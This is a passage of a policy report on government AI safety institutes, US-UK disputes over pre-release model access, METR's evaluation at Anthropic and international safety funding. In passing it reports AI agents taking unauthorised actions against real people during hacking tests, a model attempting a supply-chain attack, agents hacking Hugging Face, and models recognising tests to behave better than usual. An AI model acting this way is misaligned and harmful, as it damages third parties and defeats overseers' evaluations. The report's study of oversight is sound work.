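UK AISI grew out of a taskforce that Sunak's government had set up earlier in 2023 with £100 million. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* put both safety and security within the institute's scope and expressed hope that its research would support international governance. The institute had just over 30 researchers in May 2024. Now called the AI Security Institute, it reports more than 100 technical staff, some of them recruited from senior posts at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

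The institute began by testing whether models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, how well they acted on their own, and how easily users could get past their safeguards. It later added tests of whether models persuade people, hide their abilities, copy themselves or sabotage safety research. DSIT, the science department that housed the institute, said the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models by early 2026. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release and notes that several other countries' safety institutes use its testing software, Inspect.

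The institute's work changed less than its new name, adopted in February 2025, might suggest. In a letter to MPs, Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, said that "Security" better described a focus on weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Most of this was already within the institute's remit, and its tests for sabotage date from after the change. But the *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* objected to a new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a turn towards military uses of AI. Close ties to defence probably make it easier for Britain to share secrets with the US, but harder to recruit partners who distrust both countries.

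UK AISI's main weakness is that it cannot make a company hand over a model. It depends on companies' goodwill, and British governments have chosen more than once to leave it that way. In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. But when an MP asked a year later whether the institute would get statutory powers, a minister replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI at the point of use, as Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records. Another minister gave much the same answer that October.

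### From safety institute to CAISI

The American institute started smaller, with $10 million from Congress for 2024. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to new models before and after release. Like UK AISI, it relied on the companies' consent.

The two institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly, share access and exchange staff. They then jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. This collaboration is probably the closest the two governments have come to running the kind of laboratory Ho and colleagues proposed, though the institutes had no common budget or site.

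In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the US institute into CAISI. It kept the voluntary testing and became the industry's main point of contact in government. Lutnick also told it to assess foreign models and to resist what he considered burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Another government might therefore wonder whether CAISI was acting as a scientific partner or as an advocate for American companies.

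The two governments' scientists kept working together anyway. In September 2025 the AI Security Institute described joint work with CAISI on safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies supplied non-public tools and details for this work. In July 2026 the two bodies published an assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that they could test without anyone's permission, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models at hacking.

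By then CAISI's domestic role had grown. In May 2026 it announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from the administration's earlier emphasis on rapid innovation without guardrails.

### What Washington can order

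CAISI tests models by agreement, but its parent, the Commerce Department, can restrict exports. In June 2026 the department used this power to issue a directive against Anthropic, three days after the company launched its Fable 5 model. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* traces the directive partly to a dispute over a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. About ten days before the directive, President Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary scheme in which the US government would see the most capable models before any other "trusted partner". The threshold for including a model is classified.

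Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. A member of the House of Lords said Trump had given the company less than 90 minutes to cut off everyone who was not a US citizen (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Two weeks later the US government let Anthropic supply some trusted American firms, and by 1 July it had lifted the restrictions.

In the same weeks, the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, told employees this was not "our preferred long term model" for releases. By mid-July, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026), the government was choosing which companies could use new models. In August, officials met technology leaders to finalise a security review of models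 before release. The review covers only closed models, and it was unclear whether the White House would ever publish the details, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026).

These actions show that the administration is aware of some AI risks, especially hacking. It has intervened in the release of particular models more forcefully than Biden's administration did, but it responded to the danger by controlling who could use them.

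### Seventeen days in September and October

This affected Britain in early September, when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) says this was the first time the institute had missed the company's pre-release tests. Anthropic said that only certain US organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to widen access. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports fears in Britain that the US government would become the only reviewer of frontier AI.

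On 24 September, two days after Trump and Burnham met at the UN, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, and the White House did not reply to either outlet, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

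A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. The official said this had been "our policy with every new frontier model", and added that the developers were American companies. The policy must be recent, because in June a British minister told the Lords that UK AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations to get Mythos and Fable before release.

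The US government had better reasons for caution than the developers' nationality. UK AISI had disclosed that, during one of its hacking tests, AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. The institute later examined why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its target through software or suppliers the target relies on. On 1 October, the institute described new security measures and said that work remained. No American official is known to have cited this incident, but a government asked to share its most capable models could reasonably want assurance that the testing site was secure.

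On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the institute would not get to test the companies' new models. Testers can still examine a model after its release, but by then criminals can use it too.

The reversal came on 11 October. The Telegraph reported that American developers could again give UK AISI early access, and *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relays the newspaper's account of quiet lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. Access does seem to have resumed, since by December UK AISI had published results from a pre-release version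 of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2.

The usual figure of 17 days is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 by 9 September, so for that company the gap lasted at least 32 days. The June order gives US agencies a preview before any other partner, but it is unclear whether they still go first.

Butcher writes that the White House "ordered" the companies to stop sharing, whereas Stan describes a request. If it was only a request, the companies could legally have refused. But Anthropic had lost its foreign users almost overnight in June, so it had good reason to treat a request from the same government almost as an order.

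A British law giving UK AISI a right to test models would have helped only partly. A company could have answered an informal American request by pointing to its legal duty in Britain, but a binding export directive like the one in June would have forced it to break one country's law or stay out of the British market. According to Butcher, the restored access also covered Google DeepMind. If so, even a lab with its headquarters in London may have been withholding models from the British government because its owner is American.

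The Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* draws a similar lesson from the June restrictions. One of the researchers, Robert Trager, co-wrote the 2023 proposal.

### The White House Accord and Pax Silica

The American government has put much of its recent effort into arrangements it controls. On 29 September, five days after the Politico report, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

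The auditors could become useful allies of a joint laboratory, because they will need good tests and have little time to invent them. If the laboratory published its methods, an auditor in California could use them without any agreement between governments. The January standards might also be compatible with British work. UK AISI published its own view of best practice for frontier developers on 12 October, the day after the Telegraph's report, and offered to develop it with industry. If CAISI and UK AISI compared that document with the January standards, they would quickly find questions that neither institute could answer, which would make a sensible first research programme.

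The Accord is much less useful as a foundation for the laboratory itself. It depends on promises made to one president. The companies choose and pay the auditors, who may check paperwork more closely than they check the models. Neither deadline concerns what other governments may see. Separately, the Trump administration's AI task force told developers on 9 October that they must report security incidents. Those reports would be valuable to foreign researchers only if the US government shared them.

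The governments in Pax Silica, the American-led initiative on AI supply chains, are already coordinating the supply of chips and could reserve some for a laboratory. The initiative also shows that this administration will join international groups when it can set their terms.

Pax Silica exists to secure supplies and reduce dependence on rivals. It has no research staff, and China is not a member. If the founders housed a safety laboratory inside it, they would confirm China's suspicions about export controls. They could avoid most of that problem by buying hardware through Pax Silica's members and keeping the laboratory separate.

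### What the midterms may change

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. According to the newsletter Transformer, strong AI legislation has become much more likely. Trump could still veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses.

The first effect may be more information, because committees can issue subpoenas without the president's signature. A committee could demand details of the August review process, or ask who decided to keep models from Britain. Either would help British officials, who learned in September how little they could count on. A law that gave CAISI a fixed mandate and several years of funding would matter more, because a commerce secretary could not redirect CAISI as easily as Lutnick did in 2025.

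None of this amounts to support for an international laboratory. WilmerHale reports that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. A new member of Congress who won on those issues has little reason to spend money on research abroad into loss of control over AI. Although Congress can fund a joint laboratory, it cannot make the president negotiate one.

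### States, governments or agencies

The United States shows that a state can become more or less risk-conscious, both when its government changes and under a single government. Trump revoked Biden's reporting rules in January 2025, but less than 18 months later his administration was blocking a model because of its dangers. It kept British testers out in September 2026 and let them back in the following month. These changes within one presidency were as large as many that follow an election.

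Britain has been steadier than the US. UK AISI has kept growing under three prime ministers from two parties, and its testing has continued even as ministers' interest has varied. Sunak hosted a summit, the government later refused to sign the declaration in Paris, and Burnham then proposed a Manchester Compact. Steadiness is easier for Britain because it has a smaller AI industry to protect and no power over most of the models.

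The working relationship between the two institutes has held up better than either government's enthusiasm. It survived a new president, two name changes and the June directive, as the Kimi K3 assessment showed the following month. The 2023 forecast therefore fits the agencies better than the politicians in charge of them. A joint laboratory could reasonably begin with a formal agreement between CAISI and UK AISI to share staff and equipment, which would need much less from a president than creating a new international organisation would.

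But an agreement between agencies cannot guarantee access. The 2024 agreement included model sharing but did not prevent the interruption. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that UK AISI can no longer take privileged access for granted. They want it to work more on subjects where being outside both AI superpowers is an advantage, such as verification (checking what AI developers are doing). They also warn against spreading its technical staff too thinly and advise against making it a research funder. That advice is a problem for anyone hoping to build on the Alignment Project, through which the institute already funds research.

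Britain would also have to answer to its partners. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained that UK AISI had taken almost two months to respond to MPs who wanted to meet it. An institute that kept several countries' parliaments waiting that long would soon have trouble securing its funding.

### Designs that survive an election

A laboratory that opened in 2027 with a ten-year plan would operate through US presidential elections in 2028, 2032 and 2036, and at least two British general elections. If each presidential election carried a one in four chance of American withdrawal, the United States would have a 42 per cent chance of staying throughout. The founders therefore need an arrangement that still works after a member leaves.

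Paying early is the simplest protection against a later cut in funding. Suppose the laboratory costs 100 a year and the United States pays 60, the smallest share that the most worried state could pay in the six-state example. If a new president stopped the payments in January 2029, the budget would fall to 40. If the United States had instead paid 120 in each of the first two years, the laboratory would have 120 in reserve, enough to stay at full size for two more years while it looked for other members.

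The project can rely on US money only once it has left the Treasury. In July 2025, at Trump's request, Congress cancelled about $9 billion of spending it had already approved, most of it foreign aid. A promise of ten annual payments is therefore much less secure than it looks. The founders could also spend the early contributions on computing equipment, which a later Congress could not take back if the laboratory owned it and kept it abroad.

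A treaty makes it slower and more embarrassing for members to leave, but it does not make them pay. The agreement behind ITER, one of the models for the Safety Project, bars members from withdrawing in its first ten years. Congress still gave ITER only $10.7 million for 2008, after the Bush administration had asked for $160 million. Britain has been no more reliable. It belonged to ITER through the EU's nuclear body, lost its place after Brexit and decided in 2023 not to return. A treaty would also take years to negotiate, so it makes more sense once the laboratory has proved useful.

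Putting the laboratory in a third country, such as Canada or Switzerland, would protect its staff, funding and published tests from a change of government in Washington or London. It would do very little for model access, because the US government would still have authority over the companies that own the models, wherever the laboratory was. Being outside the United States did not help UK AISI in September.

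Open-weight models would partly protect a laboratory against losing access to closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute found in 2026 that the best open-weight models matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, a gap that had been six to ten months for most of 2025. A laboratory that lost all its closed models could therefore still study fairly recent abilities, but it would miss the most dangerous new ones and could no longer warn anyone before a release. If its founders planned the research so that at least half could continue on open-weight models, an interruption like the one in September would seriously disrupt the laboratory's work but would not force it to close.

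## Whether AI companies will open their models, and what civil society adds

How much a safety laboratory would lose without access to closed models depends on what it wants to study. Some research requires only the ability to query a model, while other research requires its weights. The most revealing evidence, however, may be in the company's records.

### Levels of access

| What outsiders get | Research it allows | What it could give away |
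|---|---|---|
| Queries to a released model | Tests for dangerous abilities; attempts to get past safeguards | Answers that a competitor could use to train an imitation |
| Queries to an unreleased model, with its raw reasoning | Warnings before release; checks for deception in the reasoning | The company's next product, and better material for an imitation |
| Permission to retrain a copy (fine-tuning) | Tests of how easily someone could remove the safeguards | A dangerous version of the model, if it leaks |
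| Weights and architecture | Study of how the model reaches its answers | The whole model, permanently |
| Training data, methods and internal records | Study of where behaviour comes from and how fast the company is progressing | The recipe for the next model |

Ho and colleagues proposed dividing up information among the Project's researchers and setting up an internal review process to limit leaks. A lab can also keep the weights on its own machines, run the researchers' analysis programs and send back the results. This makes theft much harder, but the lab can see what the researchers are looking for and has to lend them engineers.

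The weights of a two-year-old model may be worth less to a competitor than a spreadsheet showing which of last month's training experiments worked, so a joint laboratory could probably get old weights fairly easily.

Tests that rely only on queries are becoming less reliable because a model may notice the test and behave better than usual. *UK AISI Alignment Red Team*, a page from the MATS training programme for safety researchers, says the British team tests alignment before release across frontier companies and works on measuring and reducing this awareness. Access to a model's raw reasoning and weights can help, because testers can look for signs that it has recognised the test even when its answer doesn't show this.

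Every outsider with access is another target for thieves. METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had two security incidents in 2026. In March, attackers stole a key to public models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an opening that METR had left by mistake. METR (2026) believes that nobody obtained sensitive information. Its rules are fairly strict. METR (2026) explained in February that only the researchers directly involved know about a company's unreleased model, and that they refer to it by a codename.

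### Inside the labs or outside them

Ho and colleagues' worry about drawing safety researchers out of the labs has some merit. Inside a lab, researchers can watch failures happen, change how a model is trained and study unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, pointed out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump, but that argument fails once the unreleased models are included.

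An AI company also needs people who understand the risks when it decides whether to release a model. If they have all left for an international laboratory, the laboratory's warnings may reach the company too late and in a form that nobody there knows how to use.

On the other hand, colleagues tend to share assumptions, and their employer decides what they may publish. In a statement published by the UK government, Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, said the field needed "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches". For example, Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 relied partly on a survey about the use of the company's models. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research and concluded that the survey was weak evidence because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. METR also found that the report did not adequately support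 its conclusion. An employee might have noticed the same problems, but would have found it harder to publish them.

As a remedy, Ho and colleagues proposed giving lab researchers dual appointments or advisory roles in the Project. A researcher might spend three days a week at OpenAI and two at the Project. This would probably work well for developing methods, since the labs and the Project would learn from each other, but it would work badly for judging a particular model, because the researcher's main employer could gain or lose from the verdict. The Project would also hold secrets from several competing labs, so a researcher from OpenAI would have to stay out of discussions of Google DeepMind's unreleased models. It would be sensible for dual appointees to help design tests and for full-time staff to decide what the results mean.

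Anthropic has tried the opposite arrangement, in which outsiders come to work inside the lab.

### What the labs have let outsiders see

Most official testing of closed models depends on voluntary agreements with UK AISI and CAISI, and the White House's request in September 2026 showed how quickly such access can stop. METR has no official powers but has been given deeper access. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. Four competitors accepted the same examiner, which is encouraging for a joint laboratory.

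METR then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, estimating how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the project took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, or roughly half a person-year in total. The team held about fifteen interviews with staff and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

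METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Benchmark scores for Anthropic's models alone gave an estimate of 1.9, but including other developers' models lowered it to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up.

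Readers cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) because, METR writes, "Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Under the terms of the assessment, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could share its main conclusions about risk and disclose both that information had been removed and whether its findings depended on it.

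That reason is plausible, because evidence of how AI accelerates research would partly show others how to do it. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and an outsider cannot tell which were necessary. METR added that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the public has to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

Outside access still revealed that Anthropic's public statement about the speed-up from AI was defensible but more reassuring than its private one. The company's public risk report in August described the speed-up as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure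 exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR's reports came out, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this judgment on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

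Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. According to a Japanese report, 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), the team has six people, who get company hardware and desks, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

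The Project could use a similar arrangement, but the company should not make the final decision on redactions. Scientists with security clearance from two or three member governments could read the full evidence and decide what had to stay secret and for how long. Mowshowitz would like Congress to demand the full report, but a company would probably accept such a review more readily from an institution it had helped to found than from a congressional committee.

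### What lab staff and leaders ask for

Some people in the labs want more outside control. On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Such tools would have to include ways to measure how much of a lab's research is done by AI and to check that a company that promised to slow down has done so. Research on these problems would suit the AI Safety Project well, but employees can't promise the project access to their employers' models.

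Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the labs. The government could block risky training, and a lab would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. David Sacks called Amodei's plan regulatory capture. Amodei opposes a general pause.

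METR's assessment at Anthropic took 78 days and covered one question at one company. Under a 60-day wait, the company could have proceeded before METR finished, so evaluators would need to be in place, with tests ready, before the wait began. The measures Amodei listed would create a strong demand for what a shared laboratory could produce, though such a laboratory is not among them.

Many people do not trust Anthropic's warnings about AI. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" because it warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop unilateral commitments to pause. They had counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. The signatories range from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so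 they may agree on little beyond their criticism of Anthropic.

Anthropic has long answered this kind of criticism by arguing that powerful AI is coming anyway, so safety-minded companies should be at the forefront. This argument has some merit, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks after Anthropic published one in 2023. But any lab that thinks it is more careful than its rivals can use the same argument to keep racing. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic have slowed part of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents, so they have acted on their warnings to some extent.

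Lab leaders are clearly aware of the risk, as Ho and colleagues assumed, but they respond to it partly by trying to beat their competitors. For the Project's founders, a company's sincerity matters less than whether it will sign terms of access that it cannot later withdraw.

### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project, the research fund led by UK AISI, has already brought governments, labs and charities together, with much less at stake for the labs. Australia's safety institute has joined the British and Canadian public bodies behind it. UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* and the government's other announcements give these figures:

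| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Funding at launch, July 2025 | Over £15 million |
| Funding by February 2026 | £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI |
| Applications | Over 800, from 466 institutions in 42 countries |
| Proposals shortlisted | 101 |
| Projects funded | 60, in 8 countries |
| Size of grants | £50,000 to £1 million |

The sources mostly agree, but two from the UK government describe the £27 million differently. In February the government described it as money available for research, while the project's website now says that over £27 million was awarded to more than 60 projects. £27 million split among 60 projects would average £450,000 each. Some of the support is not cash, since DIGIT reported at the launch that it included up to £5 million in cloud computing credits.

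Demand was high, since only about one application in 13 succeeded. Applicants came from 42 countries, but the money went to only eight. Canada also seems to pay for its own researchers. Amii (2026), a research institute in Alberta, reports that projects by four scientists in Canada were chosen, and that two of the four, both at Amii, were funded by a Canadian programme. This arrangement is easy to defend to Canadian taxpayers, but it does not spread money across borders as a common budget would.

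In one project, LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow. In another project, economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, including what a system should be made to forget. A team at Stanford is testing a training method whose outcome should be easier to predict.

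The first grants date from February 2026, so it is too early to judge the results, but papers have begun to appear. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), which the fund and the charitable funder Coefficient Giving paid for, examines a way of teaching a model good behaviour partway through its training. OpenAI published its own study of that approach in March. Independent research can add outside stress tests of methods that labs are also investigating, as this paper does.

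The same sort of coalition supported *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), though the paper is not necessarily a product of the fund. According to its acknowledgements, UK AISI provided time on a supercomputer in Bristol, OpenAI and Anthropic gave credits for using their models, and Coefficient Giving supported the research group.

The coalition did not require any company to open its most valuable models. Grantees can get computing power, credits for queries and advice from UK AISI's researchers, which mostly corresponds to the top row of the access table. The coalition is therefore good evidence that governments, labs and charities will pay for safety research together, but weak evidence that the labs would give a joint institution their model weights.

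The programme's future is also uncertain. The government promised a second round for summer 2026, but the website now says that a similar programme is unlikely this year. UK AISI still expects to offer other academic grants. A laboratory with 200 staff could not wait for the next call for applications as a researcher can.

### Evidence that rivals can agree on

Governments need a shared account of the danger before they can decide what to study, so civil society's contribution starts well before anyone builds a laboratory. The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the Bletchley summit, gives them this account. Bengio chairs it, and independent scientists write it by reviewing published research. Ninety-six experts contributed to the first full edition, in January 2025. Thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated an advisory panel, but the writers kept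 control of the text. Britain has supported the work through a secretariat at UK AISI.

This method lets governments feel involved without allowing any of them to delete an inconvenient finding. Its weakness is that reviewers can only summarise what researchers have published. If the best evidence on a subject is in a redacted report, the world's leading experts will have to write their review without it.

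The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities is closer to a work plan. The Singaporean government brought scientists together in May, and more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. Five of the 14 steering committee members work for Chinese organisations. Officials from the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes took part, but the listed affiliations include no US government agency.

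The contributors agreed on research in four areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling systems after release, and helping society withstand failures. The list includes secure facilities for outside evaluators and ways to test models that can recognise when they are being tested. The contributors did not commit money, and their list is too broad to settle which research should take priority. Still, the founders of a joint laboratory could take its first research programme largely from this document, which Chinese scientists helped write.

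The document also warns supporters of the Project that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, and that better methods will not be enough unless companies have stronger reasons to use them.

Scientists played a similar part in nuclear arms control, where they made verification easier but could not make their governments want it. The Pugwash conferences, named after the Canadian village where they began in 1957, brought American and Soviet scientists together to talk privately. In 1962 participants suggested that sealed, automatic seismic stations could detect secret nuclear tests. Soviet leaders took up the idea, but the two governments could not agree on how many on-site inspections to allow, and the test ban treaty of 1963 left out underground explosions.

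Pugwash shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with one of its founders, Joseph Rotblat. AI scientists have a harder task in one respect, because many leading AI researchers work for companies that compete with one another and own the evidence, while the leading nuclear physicists mostly worked for governments or universities. A private dialogue between professors would miss much of what matters, so Singapore was right to invite the companies.

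### Public pressure

Campaigners can make it risky for politicians to lose interest. Groups that share few other causes have endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping humans in charge of AI. They include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, Parents RISE!, and AI safety campaigns such as ControlAI and Pause AI.

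A coalition like this can reach voters that a group of computer scientists can't. But a teachers' union is likely to care most about classrooms and jobs, and few of its members will ask a candidate about interpretability research. Public pressure will probably do more to get companies regulated than to get a laboratory funded. It could still help outsiders get access to models, because a company that refuses has to explain why in public.

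The same campaigners can be awkward partners for a project that depends on the labs. An organisation that has just signed a statement against Anthropic may struggle to negotiate with it for model weights, so it makes sense for different groups to do the campaigning and the testing.

### Money and careers

Outside scrutiny is useful only if the people doing it are free to reach unwelcome conclusions. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees and that it shares a building with some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated people in a company's accounts department would normally have to step aside from auditing it.

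Amodei had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges is right that this makes the evaluators seem more independent than they are, since a bank, unlike an AI company, cannot remove its supervisor. But METR has in the past disclaimed the role of auditor, and its record does not suggest that it defers to the companies. It criticised Anthropic's February report, and in November it published an estimate of acceleration that the company had described more cautiously. In September Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, pointed out that there are no settled ways to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Even a fully independent auditor would therefore have no agreed standard to audit against.

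METR relies on donations and says its policy is to avoid conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest. But it still needs the companies' models to do its work, so a company can influence an evaluator like METR without paying it. Much of METR's recent output concerns events inside labs, such as the brief investigation, featured on its home page, of the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face.

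Some philanthropists who fund AI safety work also have financial links to the labs. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a prominent safety campaign group, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. The other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune provides much of Coefficient Giving's money, and Eric Schmidt, a founder of Schmidt Sciences, which backs the Alignment Project. A charity that depends on these donors might hesitate to recommend something that would ruin Anthropic. Their investments don't show that they interfere with research, however, and it is natural that people who worried early about AI funded both safety research and a company that promised to be careful.

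The Center for AI Safety is not free of such links either. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, has advised xAI, which competes with Anthropic.

People also move between AI companies, civil society and government. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, founded the research centre where METR began, and in 2024 became head of AI safety at the US institute. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the institute has expanded a research agreement with Google DeepMind. A testing body that refused to hire former lab staff would know much less about models. Moves from government to labs are riskier, because an official who hopes for a job at a lab may press it less hard. Making testers wait a year or so before joining a company they had examined would reduce that temptation, but it would also make recruitment harder.

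Two of the Alignment Project's advisers have ties to organisations that fund it or receive its grants, and its organisers could easily manage these ties better. Bengio sits on the advisory board, and LawZero, which he founded, received a grant. Zico Kolter, another adviser, was on OpenAI's board when the fund started, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, and OpenAI later gave about a fifth of the money. The UK AI Security Institute's list of advisers gives only his university post. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, and Particle's *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project* reports OpenAI's assurance that its contribution will not affect which projects are chosen. These are reasonable protections, but the organisers should also publish each adviser's interests and say who stayed out of which decisions.

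Some groups already disclose more. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, states that three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells testing to labs and governments. It adds that several of its recommendations could expand the market for Irregular's services, so readers can discount the advice accordingly. Anthropic says its evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially. Accenture fits the second requirement poorly, because it and Anthropic announced a large business partnership in December 2025.

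The dispute over Matt Clifford's roles at ARIA and Anthropic, which both back the Alignment Project, illustrates the limits of disclosure. In a published letter to the AI minister, Chi Onwurah asked whether the government would ever consider a conflict of interest too serious to manage by recusal from individual decisions. At a joint laboratory, recusal should not be enough for the director or anyone who decides what to publish, and they should have no current job at or shares in a frontier lab.

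If companies, like governments, paid their contributions early, none could punish the laboratory for an unfavorable finding by withholding money. But access to new models can't be collected in advance like money. Unless a law or binding contract prevents it, a company can stop sharing new models the day after an embarrassing report, and the laboratory's researchers will know this as they write.

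## Whether small founding groups grow

A single company or government would find it harder to disrupt a laboratory with thirty members than one with three, and more developers would probably use the larger laboratory's findings. Ho and colleagues wanted broad membership in the long run but did not explain how a small founding group would achieve this. The closest existing group, the Network, has made some progress on shared methods but has not added any members.

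### The same ten members

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its mission statement (2024) listed ten members: government bodies from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the European Commission. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the same ten members in July 2026, 20 months later.

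The founders had already narrowed the group. According to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), Germany and Italy signed the Seoul statement that led to the Network but were not among its initial members, and the US government announced Kenya as the final one instead. China had attended the Bletchley summit but was not an initial member either, and Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* called it "notable by its absence".

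By the launch, experts from three member countries, the US, the UK and Singapore, had already run the same tests on one of Meta's Llama models to see whether they got similar results. The U.S. Department of Commerce also announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, such as fake images and audio. Later joint tests covered several languages, including Kiswahili.

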